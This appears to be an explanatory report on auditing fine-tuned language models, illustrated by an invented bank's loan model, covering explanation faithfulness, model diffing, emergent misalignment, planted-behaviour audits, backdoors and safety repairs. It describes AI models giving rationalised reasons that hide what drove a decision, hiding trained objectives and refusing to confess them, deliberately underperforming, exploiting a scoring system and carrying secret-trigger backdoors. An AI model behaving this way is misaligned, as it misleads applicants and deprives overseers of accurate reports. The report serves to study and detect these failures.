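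Developers can also train models specifically to give faithful explanations. Cheah (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two models with 8 billion weights each for disclosing what had influenced their answers. Their scores on one measure of faithfulness rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and the improvement extended to some tasks outside the training data. An earlier attempt, in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), made a model more faithful on one dataset, but the model lost about 20% of its accuracy. A bank that trained its model this way would have to check the model's loan decisions again afterwards.

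Rewording the request for an explanation is easier, but it can make the explanation less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text just enough to change their own verdict on it. Telling the models to pick out the important evidence first made their edits look more like a person's but match the models' real behaviour less well. An instruction to "cite evidence from the file" might likewise make a refusal letter look better without making it a more accurate account of the decision.

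### The reasons the bank's model drafts

The bank's model learned to draft reasons from those that loan officers had written. During training, its error fell when it gave a higher probability to an officer's words, regardless of what led the model to its own recommendation. It can therefore learn to cite an applicant's debts as the reason after the word "refuse", whether or not they affected its decision.

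Fine-tuning is very good at making a model imitate human explanations. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared people's explanations with those of a model fine-tuned on human judgments, after converting both into numbers that represent their meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the average human explanation and the average model explanation had a similarity between 0.99 and 1. This similarity doesn't prove that the model's stated reasons are false, but it makes them much harder to doubt.

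The officers' own reasons may have been inaccurate. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. An officer who distrusted a postcode may have sincerely given debts as the reason. The model would then be copying the officer's rationalisation to justify a decision it reached in some other way.

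Some training methods deliberately produce explanations that hide how the model reached its decision. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes one for loan decisions. When a model gets a decision wrong, it is told to work out why, decide again, and write its message to the loan officer "as if this is the initial evaluation". The message may be a sound argument for the right decision, but it leaves out the model's earlier mistake and how it was corrected.

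Plunkett and colleagues' result is less reassuring for the bank than it might seem, because the bank's training examples are full of stock phrases that its model could repeat. The training examples in their study contained choices and no explanations, so their model had no such phrases to draw on.

Training the model to write its reasons before its recommendation would not be enough either. The reasons could then influence the recommendation, and the model might pass every test that Lobo and colleagues used. But an applicant's postcode could still make the model more likely to write "debts too high", and those words could lead it to refuse her. The letter would accurately report that last step but omit the postcode's influence.

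One simple check the bank can run is to take files that the model refused, replace the recommendation with the word "approve", and let the model continue. If the model then writes reasons for approval that are as fluent as its reasons for refusal, its reasons follow from whatever decision comes before them and are poor evidence of what caused the decision.

In the second, the bank takes 400 refusals for which the model's stated reason was debts and runs each application again, first with typical debts and then with the original debts and a different postcode. Suppose that 150 become approvals after the first change and 230 after the second. The 250 applications that were still refused with typical debts would not have been approved on lower debts alone. Debts may still have counted against some of those applicants, but the bank has no basis for calling debts the main reason, and it has found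 a serious problem with postcodes.

The bank should therefore base its refusal notices on tests like the second one and use the model, at most, to put the results into plain words. These tests don't require access to the model's weights, but they can find only the influences that someone thinks to test.

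## Can looking inside a model show what fine-tuning changed?

A bank that has both the original model and the fine-tuned version can also compare how the two work inside, which may reveal an influence that nobody thought to test for. Researchers call this model diffing.

### How researchers read a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a typical model with 8 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations change with the text.

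A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers learn more from directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. One way to find a direction is to compare activations on opposing prompts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction for harmlessness by taking a model's average activation on 150 prompts that tell it to be safe and subtracting its average on 150 that tell it to ignore safety. The inner product of any new activation with this direction measures how far the activation points towards harmlessness.

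A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one thing, such as whether a loan file mentions a particular district. Someone has to choose that thing in advance and supply labelled examples. If the probe works, the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it when it recommends refusing a loan.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes the need to choose in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation x from a handful of them:

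x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength, which is zero for almost every feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The SAE has many more features than the model has activations because models seem to use the same activations to represent many overlapping concepts. A person or another model then labels each feature, usually after reading the texts that activate it most.

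Researchers test whether a feature affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is writing. If adding a feature labelled "sarcasm" makes the answers sarcastic and subtracting it makes them plain, the label is probably about right and the feature influences what the model writes.

### Subtracting one model from the other

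The simplest form of model diffing needs no dictionary. Researchers run the same text through both models, subtract the starting model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token, and average the result over many texts:

δ = average of (h_tuned − h_start)

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. If the averages were (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) for the starting model and (0.3, −0.9, 1.7) for the fine-tuned one, δ would be (0.1, 0.1, 1.2), with most of the change in the third number. Averaging evens out differences specific to particular texts and leaves the change that fine-tuning makes across all of them.

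Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the activations from halfway through each model, for only the first five tokens of each sample. They identified the words that each difference most strongly promoted, then used the difference to steer the fine-tuned model as it answered unrelated requests. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a method for baking cakes.

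People can easily see patterns in such results when they already know the answer. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game that involved hiding a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Another model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

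| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly helped, but the 91% mostly measures success at naming the subject of the fine-tuning data. A bank that fine-tuned its model on loan files already knows the subject. It would want to know what else the model learned from those files, and the 30% is closer to measuring that.

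A newer method describes activation differences in sentences. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it identified the secret word for most of the word-guessing models tested. Further training on activation differences could improve the method, though by amounts that varied widely between models.

### Whether ordinary fine-tunes leave the same traces

Minder and colleagues doubt that their results would carry over to ordinary fine-tunes. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes in its internal activity, whatever text it reads. The researchers tested this by replacing that part of the fine-tuned models' activity with the corresponding part from the starting models. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The trace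 therefore looks like overfitting, which more varied training should reduce.

Adding one part of web text to every ten parts of false-fact data made the traces much weaker. When the two were mixed equally, no agent averaged a grade above 2. This was partly because the models, especially the Llama model, had learned the false facts less well. Models that other researchers had adapted to a field in a more realistic way showed fainter traces, and training for general chat left little or no trace.

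The invented bank's 20,000 loan files share a format and a subject, so its fine-tuned model would probably have a readable trace, probably about loans. A bias against certain postcodes would affect only some of the files, and there is little reason to expect it to appear in an average over web text. The bank could instead run both models on real applications and check whether the difference changes with the postcode, but the experiment with the 33 models did not test anything like that.

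### One dictionary for both models

An SAE trained on the starting model can describe the fine-tuned one only in terms of features that the starting model already had. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both. Each feature has one strength z, which the two models share, and two directions, a for the starting model and b for the fine-tuned one:

h_start ≈ Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ and h_tuned ≈ Σᵢ zᵢbᵢ

Comparing the lengths of the two directions shows which model a feature belongs to:

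rᵢ = ‖bᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A ratio near 0.5 means both models have the feature. A ratio near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a ratio near 0 suggests that fine-tuning removed it.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because they are trained to reconstruct the activations as a whole, and a small change that appears in few texts adds little to the error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, also trained the crosscoder to predict the difference between the models and reserved 80% of its dictionary for features that might differ. For each of ten test models, they steered with the three features that seemed most specific to the fine-tuned version and read the texts that most activated those features. They found a feature tied to the trained behaviour in all ten models, compared with four to six for older crosscoders.

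Kassem and colleagues also gave the method two identical copies of a Llama model. The ratios all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so it did not report a difference where there was none. A harder test would be a harmless fine-tune, which changes the model but leaves nothing dangerous to find. They also knew which behaviour each of their ten models had learned, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognise.

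The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that some features that seem to belong to one model are partly a product of how the crosscoder was trained. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a way to reduce this confusion with an ordinary SAE. Researchers retrain the SAE in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately, and keep only the features that appear once both are present. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does with Llama and Qwen, so a bank might use one when it replaces its model altogether.

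### Features behind emergent misalignment

The best-known result of model diffing concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in other ways too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these features in turn and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

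The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

In the experiment most useful to an auditor, the researchers mixed good and bad training data. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. A feature might therefore give an early warning that ordinary tests miss.

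But Wang and colleagues describe their study as a fairly easy audit, because they knew what they were looking for and had prompts that reliably brought it out. When they ranked features using only the training data, without those prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone would then have had to read the list and realise which features mattered.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the work on four open models with a better control. They compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field would largely cancel out. They chose 126 promising features by hand, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. Adding one feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.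 Strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role had the opposite effect, cutting misalignment in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

In the same experiments, most of the features that changed the most had nothing to do with alignment, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how much it affected behaviour. An auditor who checked features in order of how much they changed could spend a long time on ones for formatting and sentence structure.

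Nghiem and colleagues tried to use internal changes to warn of misalignment. They tracked seven traits during training, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and trained a small statistical model to predict misalignment from the seven numbers. They tested it on 468 saved versions of models from 36 training runs, using datasets it had not seen. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions (about 4 of 217) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about 5 of 251). Each check needs only 115 neutral prompts, and nobody has to read or grade any answers.

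Harmless fine-tuning also changes the seven numbers. Two of the Llama runs had drifted about equally far along the main direction of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the full set of seven numbers distinguished them. The alarm also has to be trained on runs with known outcomes. It needed 12 for each model and may need new ones if the training method changes. That is a lot for a bank that fine-tunes once a year, but a developer that fine-tunes the same model for thousands of API customers could spread the cost.

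### Audits of models with planted behaviour

A fairer test of these tools is to hide something in a model and see whether people can find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. The result shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. In another such test that year, researchers who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

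Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

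With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. They used a second model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers at once. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

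One exception was a set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation. For one version, the agent noticed this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which had pointed it towards features about governance. With the better prompting tools, the agent noticed it 15 times. In other cases the SAE produced a good clue but the agent did not follow it up. A stronger agent might have done better with the same clues.

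*AuditBench* seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with internal evidence than without it, but differences between the experiments may explain this. The internal tools in *AuditBench* examined only the finished model, without subtracting the model it came from. Minder and colleagues compared their method with plain prompting, which is weaker than the best prompting tools in *AuditBench*. And 20 of their 33 models were trained on synthetic documents, a method that Sheshadri and colleagues found makes hidden behaviour easier to uncover. Looking inside therefore probably helps less than the gap between 91% and 39% suggests, at least for models trained to hide something.

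Auditors can also compare two models without looking inside either. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users and had a language model summarise the differences. This worked about as well as a method that ran the answers through an SAE. Both methods identified a model that gave risky financial advice. Neither detected that another model assumed its user was a woman, because the assumption hardly ever showed in answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. Prompts chosen to bring out the assumption might also have revealed it, and a lender can write prompts that test for assumptions about sex, religion or postcode without special tools.

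### What a comparison can miss

An SAE only approximates a model's activations, so its dictionary of features is incomplete, and the part it fails to reconstruct may contain the change that matters. Different SAEs can also divide the same activations into different features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same loan model and list largely different features.

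Labelling the features also involves judgement. Vetter and colleagues relied on automatically generated descriptions and then sorted the features by hand, which they say is subjective and likely to overlook features whose descriptions don't sound relevant. A feature labelled "addresses" might respond to house numbers, rural areas or the layout of a form.

Refusal illustrates how hard it can be to isolate even a familiar behaviour. If refusal depended on one direction, an auditor could measure that direction before and after fine-tuning. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, build on evidence that it involves several, and describe it as a cone:

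C = { α₁b₁ + … + αₖbₖ, with every α ≥ 0 }

The b's are the directions, and any combination of them with non-negative weights lies in the cone. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and followed its activations on harmful prompts. The activations moved away from the original cone, and the cone also shifted. An auditor who tracked a single direction taken from the starting model could miss much of this. The auditor also can't simply treat the directions one at a time, because changing one may affect another even when the two are at right angles. Kassem and colleagues found a single feature that raised or lowered refusals when they steered with it, but a feature can have that effect without being the whole mechanism.

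Random variation between training runs also makes it harder to tell what fine-tuning changed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model several times, changing only the random seed, and measured how much the strongest links between features had changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned versions differed from the starting model by 0.057 to 0.061 and from one another by 0.034 to 0.038. A single before-and-after comparison therefore includes a good deal of random variation as well as the effect of the training data.

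Repeating the training helps, but it takes many reruns. If fine-tuning had no effect beyond this random variation, the starting model would be like one more run, and with k reruns it could still differ most from the rest with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1). Four reruns can't bring that below 20%, however large the measured difference. To reach the conventional 5%, a bank would need 19. For two other training methods, the researchers could not clearly separate the change from the variation between reruns, and they warn against treating this as proof that nothing had changed.

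Harmless fine-tuning can also produce results that look like detections. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For every model with a backdoor, they trained a control on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so these results reflected the prompts, not the hidden behaviour. Every method they compared failed on some backdoor or some attempt to disguise one. The researchers scored each method by how highly it ranked a word they already knew to be relevant, which a real auditor would not know in advance.

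Every method that compares activations or weights requires the weights of both models. The invented bank has both sets, but when a bank fine-tunes through an API, only the developer has the weights and could make the comparison.

Even with full access, an auditor would have no pass mark to apply. Under a rule that no worrying feature may become more than 20% more active, for example, the result would depend on the auditor's choice of SAE, layer and texts, and on who decided which features were worrying. The rule would also rely on the size of the change, which did not predict the effect on behaviour in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. Nghiem and colleagues did set a threshold, but they had to measure behaviour first to interpret the internal numbers, because they defined a dangerous model as one that gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

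### What a regulator could do with the results

Today, these methods can give a regulator at most a lead on what to test. Suppose the bank runs both models on 2,000 old applications and finds that a feature labelled "names of districts" is three times as active after fine-tuning. It can then change only the postcode in several hundred applications and count how many recommendations change. If many do, the bank has found a problem, whether or not the label was right. If none do, the feature may have become more active only because loan files contain many addresses. A supervisor could reasonably ask a bank that has both sets of weights to make this comparison and list the tests it ran as a result.

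A comparison that finds no relevant change is only weak evidence that there was none. The dictionary may lack the relevant feature, the texts may not have activated it, or a reader may have overlooked its label. The supervisor should not accept such a result as a substitute for testing the model on loan applications.

These methods are also poorly suited to explaining why the bank refused one applicant. Most of them average over many texts, and a change typical of the model may have played no part in her case. Subtraction also hides what the two models share. If the starting model was already biased against her postcode, the difference between the models could be close to zero even though the postcode was the reason for the refusal. Researchers could suppress a postcode feature while the model processes her file and see whether the recommendation changes. Changing the postcode in the file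 would be simpler, and the bank would not have to trust anyone's label for the feature.

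## Which controls are proposed for fine-tuned models in high-risk uses, and do they work?

A bank can try to stop fine-tuning from weakening its model, repair the damage afterwards, or limit the harm a faulty model can do. Researchers have tested the first two approaches, mostly by counting how often a model refuses harmful requests. Controls such as release gates and change-control plans come mainly from supervisors, and there is little experimental evidence that they reduce harm.

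### Choosing the training data

The bank could score each loan file separately and remove the riskiest ones. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the files as a set, so that together they improve the model's performance on the task while changing its other behaviour as little as possible.

The method needs a pool of loan files, a small set of carefully checked examples of the task, and a reference set of prompts on which the model should keep behaving as before. It first looks for the best small change in the weights, Δθ:

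maximise −gᵀΔθ, subject to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the gradient of the error on the checked examples, so −gᵀΔθ is the expected improvement. F is the Fisher information matrix for the reference prompts, the same kind of matrix that Springer and colleagues used to estimate a loss of safety. The bank sets ρ, its budget for unwanted change, and ε limits the size of the step. When both limits matter, the best change is proportional to

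−(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number chosen so that the change just uses up the budget. Suppose two directions would improve the task equally, but F is 25 for the first and 1 for the second. With α = 1, the method moves 1/26 of a unit in the first direction and 1/2 in the second, or 13 times as far in the one that disturbs less. It then picks the files whose combined effect comes closest to this change.

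In a medical test, Jung and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on a quarter of a pool of 2,000 exam questions. When their method chose the questions, accuracy on a second medical exam rose by 1.5 percentage points and a truthfulness score fell by 0.038. When the questions were chosen at random, accuracy rose by 3.3 points and the score fell by 0.069. The method avoided a little under half of the loss in truthfulness but gave up more than half of the gain in accuracy. This trade-off was hard to avoid because 77% of the questions improved the task partly through directions that also affected the reference behaviour. In a coding test, the method kept nearly all of the gain and changed the model's stereotype bias less than random selection did, although the bias results varied widely between runs.

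The four main experiments measured bias, truthfulness, maths and general knowledge, but not refusal. The method also preserves the starting model's faults along with its other behaviour. Seth and colleagues' credit assistant, for example, was biased before fine-tuning, and a lender would want to correct that. The bank should also check which borrowers the selection leaves out, since a set chosen to change the model least might contain few who are self-employed.

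### Keeping records

Supervisors expect a bank to document its models. For a fine-tuned model, the useful records are the exact version of the starting model, the training files, the settings and random seed, and the test results from before and after training. Seth and colleagues' software library, SafeTune, can store a run's settings in a single file so that someone else can repeat the run.

The bank may be unable to repair the model without records, although records don't make a model safer by themselves. Most quick repairs need the weights of the starting model, and defences that act during training need the training data. Han and Takahashi (2026) point out in *Safety Direction Adapter* that organisations often download models without learning how someone else fine-tuned them. A bank in that position can still test the model, but it can't rerun the training with a defence.

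### Protecting refusals during training

RefusalGuard, proposed by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, tries to keep training away from the internal directions on which refusal depends. It freezes all the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers. The training minimises

L = L_task + λ‖Pδ‖²

where δ is an edit to the activations and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty is averaged over the edited tokens, and λ sets its weight. If an activation had three numbers and only the first concerned refusal, an edit of (0.3, 0.8, −0.2) would add 0.09λ to the error. The other two numbers could change freely.

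Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested RefusalGuard by training models on ten harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA training, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered between 68% and 75% of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, they answered between 1% and 3%. RefusalGuard also reduced accuracy on maths problems, from 76.0% to 67.0% for Llama and from 70.5% to 60.4% for Gemma. The researchers call this loss modest, but a bank might consider it significant.

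Their safety figures also need checking. In the same results, between 21% and 35% of the protected models' answers scored at or near the top of a harmfulness scale, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of at least 97%.

An older method, SafeLoRA (2024), has the advantage of an independent test. It uses the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights to estimate the directions in which safety training changed the model. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects each layer's change onto those directions and replaces the change with its projection if the two differ too much. This requires no further training or safety data.

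Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. These are the results for the most accurate version of each of the two larger models.

| Starting model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 68.5% | 6.9% | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1% | 3.6% | 69.9% | 6.7% |
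| Qwen3 8B, maths | 76.8% | 7.0% | 81.6% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7% | 5.7% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

SafeLoRA made both models safer when they trained on maths, but less accurate and less safe when they trained on science. Choosing the safest Llama science version instead reduced harmful answers to 3.3%, but accuracy was 6.3 points lower than with LoRA. Differences of a few points may partly reflect errors by Llama Guard, the automated judge. Even so, the bank can't assume that a defence that worked on one task will work on loan files.

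### A defence that made models less safe

Vaccine, another defence from 2024, was meant for developers to use during safety training, before any customer fine-tunes the model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. The first finds the small disturbance to the model that most increases its error on the safety examples, and the second trains the model to withstand it. In experiments, Vaccine reduced the damage from later harmful fine-tuning, but it took more computing power and sometimes lowered performance.

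*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* tested Vaccine and other defences with entirely harmless training data. The attack success rate was 4.5% before fine-tuning, and the table gives the rates afterwards.

| Defence | After medical training | After finance training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 81% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |
| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
| SAFT with RepAnchor (the paper's own method) | 4.0% | 2.0% |

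A hospital that added Vaccine to its medical fine-tuning would have turned a moderate problem into an almost total loss of safeguards. According to the paper, this happens because Vaccine disturbs the model in the direction that raises its error on the training data. When that data contains nothing about harmful requests, the disturbance can push the model towards harmful behaviour instead of teaching it to resist.

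The paper's own method, SAFT, compares the model throughout training with a frozen copy of the original. It looks for the disturbance that would make their outputs differ most, and trains the model to stay close to the copy despite that disturbance. RepAnchor penalizes changes in the most vulnerable layers. The results are impressive, but researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than the methods they compare it with.

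By contrast, a defence that Seth and colleagues label SafeGrad/Vaccine gave Llama 3.1 8B an average refusal rate of 93.6% after legal training, compared with 51.9% without a defence. Accuracy on legal questions was also 10.1 points higher. The defence combines two methods, but Vaccine may have contributed little to the good result, because SafeGrad removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Seven other defences barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments.

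The use of a particular defence is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A bank that uses one should also train a version without it on the same files and run the same tests on both. The extra training run takes little compute with LoRA, and without the comparison the bank cannot tell whether the defence helped.

### Repairing the finished model

Some methods repair a fine-tuned model in seconds or minutes by editing its weights directly. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, call theirs SPECTRA. They first find the starting model's refusal direction r by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Then they change selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

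W' = W + α r rᵀ Π W

Π keeps only the output directions that are most active when the model processes harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the repair. If a matrix used to produce the output h, it now produces

h' = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

The push towards refusal therefore depends on the prompt. If rᵀΠh were 20 for a request to forge a payslip and 1 for an ordinary loan question, an α of 0.5 would give pushes of 10 and 0.5.

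Chhabra and colleagues tested SPECTRA on five public models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The repair worked best on a finance version of Gemma 2, reducing the number of harmful financial requests it answered from 102 of 142 to 10. That model's accuracy on financial questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.7%, but its score on a general reading test fell by 5 points. A finance version of Llama 2 hardly changed, going from 12 harmful answers to 10. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 points. The researchers had to choose the repair's strength separately for each model, so a bank would need to do the same.

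Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) also takes a safety direction from the starting model, but stores it as a small separate file, much like a LoRA adapter. One file can serve every model fine-tuned from the same original, and the bank can remove it if it causes problems. SDA was tested on eight public models related to a small Llama model. Their average score across safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability was 4.2 points below the original chat model's. SDA recovered 2.3 of those points, mostly through gains in safety and resistance to cyber misuse, but did little to restore general ability. On a family of Qwen models, safety gains came with a larger increase in wrongful refusals.

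The effect of all these repairs depends on how strongly they are applied. Seth and colleagues tested a simpler repair on a medical model, adding to its weights the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and those of its base. At full strength, the repair cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to 13.5% and accuracy on medical questions to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it instead raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

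The most relevant evidence for a lender is how repair affected Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant. They edited the model's weights, then steered its activations while it generated text.

| Stage | Refuses general harmful requests | Refuses to break fair-lending rules | Justifies answers by sex, religion or similar | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
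| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After repair | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After repair and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The repaired assistant was safer than the team's original model when judged by general refusals, but it still gave biased justifications far more often. The lending tests were small, and the team's company sells licences for the software, but the gap between the first and third columns is too large to ignore. No method described here has made a model's lending decisions fair, although repair can restore refusals.

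### Guard models

A guard model checks requests before they reach the main model, and can also check answers before anyone sees them. If fine-tuning has weakened the main model, the guard may still block a harmful request. However, an organisation may want to fine-tune the guard too, for instance to teach it banking terms, and this could weaken the guard's protection.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless general instructions. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its answers for refusal words. The refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0% and WildGuard's from 35% to 5%, while Llama Guard's rose from 5% to 15%.

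These figures are probably less precise than they look, because with only 20 prompts, each answer changes the score by 5 percentage points. Guard models normally label requests as safe or unsafe, so searching their answers for refusals is a poor test. That may be why 90% of Llama Guard's answers counted as neither refusal nor compliance even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, none of Granite Guardian's answers could be classified and several internal measurements were exactly zero, so the training may simply have broken the model.

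Penalizing changes in Granite Guardian's safety-related activations brought its refusal rate back to 75%. In a larger test, ordinary fine-tuning raised WildGuard's attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6%.

The safest choice for the bank is to leave the guard as its developer released it and add separate rules for banking. If the bank fine-tunes the guard, it should retest the guard on labelled examples, as it would any other model. A general guard also won't detect that the loan model treats two postcodes differently, because neither the application nor the refusal looks harmful. The bank needs to run tests on pairs of applications to detect this.

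### Tests, outside review and the release gate

After any repair, the bank should repeat its lending and safety tests before releasing the model, because an edit that restores refusals changes the weights again and can affect lending decisions.

An outside reviewer is useful mainly because the team that built the model has an interest in releasing it. Anthropic's audit game and experiments by Egler and colleagues suggest that the reviewer needs to do more than chat with the model. Even with good access, Egler and colleagues' agent missed many harmful models, so a clean review shouldn't replace the bank's own tests.

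A release gate, like those in Muhammad and Yow's framework, uses the results to determine whether a model can be released. Under OSFI's guideline, the model's risk tier determines who must approve that decision. SafeTune includes a software gate that releases a model only if it meets safety thresholds. For the loan model, the bank might require that no more than 3% of recommendations change when only the applicant's sex changes, and that the refusal rate for harmful requests fall by no more than 5 percentage points.

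Such a gate is easy to defeat by trying again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the bank retrains it five times with different random seeds and submits each version, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The bank should record every attempt and keep some test cases that the development team never sees. No experiment seems to have compared the harm done by models released with and without a gate, so the argument for one depends on the evidence that fine-tuned models can fail in ways their owners don't expect.

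### Logs, monitoring and rollback

Once the model is in use, the bank should log the model version, the application, the recommendation, and the officer's decision and reasons. Without the version number, nobody could tell later which applicants a faulty update had affected.

Lenders can also use the log for monitoring. If officers normally overturn 12% of recommended refusals, chance alone would usually keep the rate between about 9% and 15% among 500 refusals a month, so a month at 18% would deserve an investigation. At a branch with 50 refusals a month, the rate could range from about 3% to 21% without any change in the model, so a small lender may need several months to notice a problem that a large one would see in weeks.

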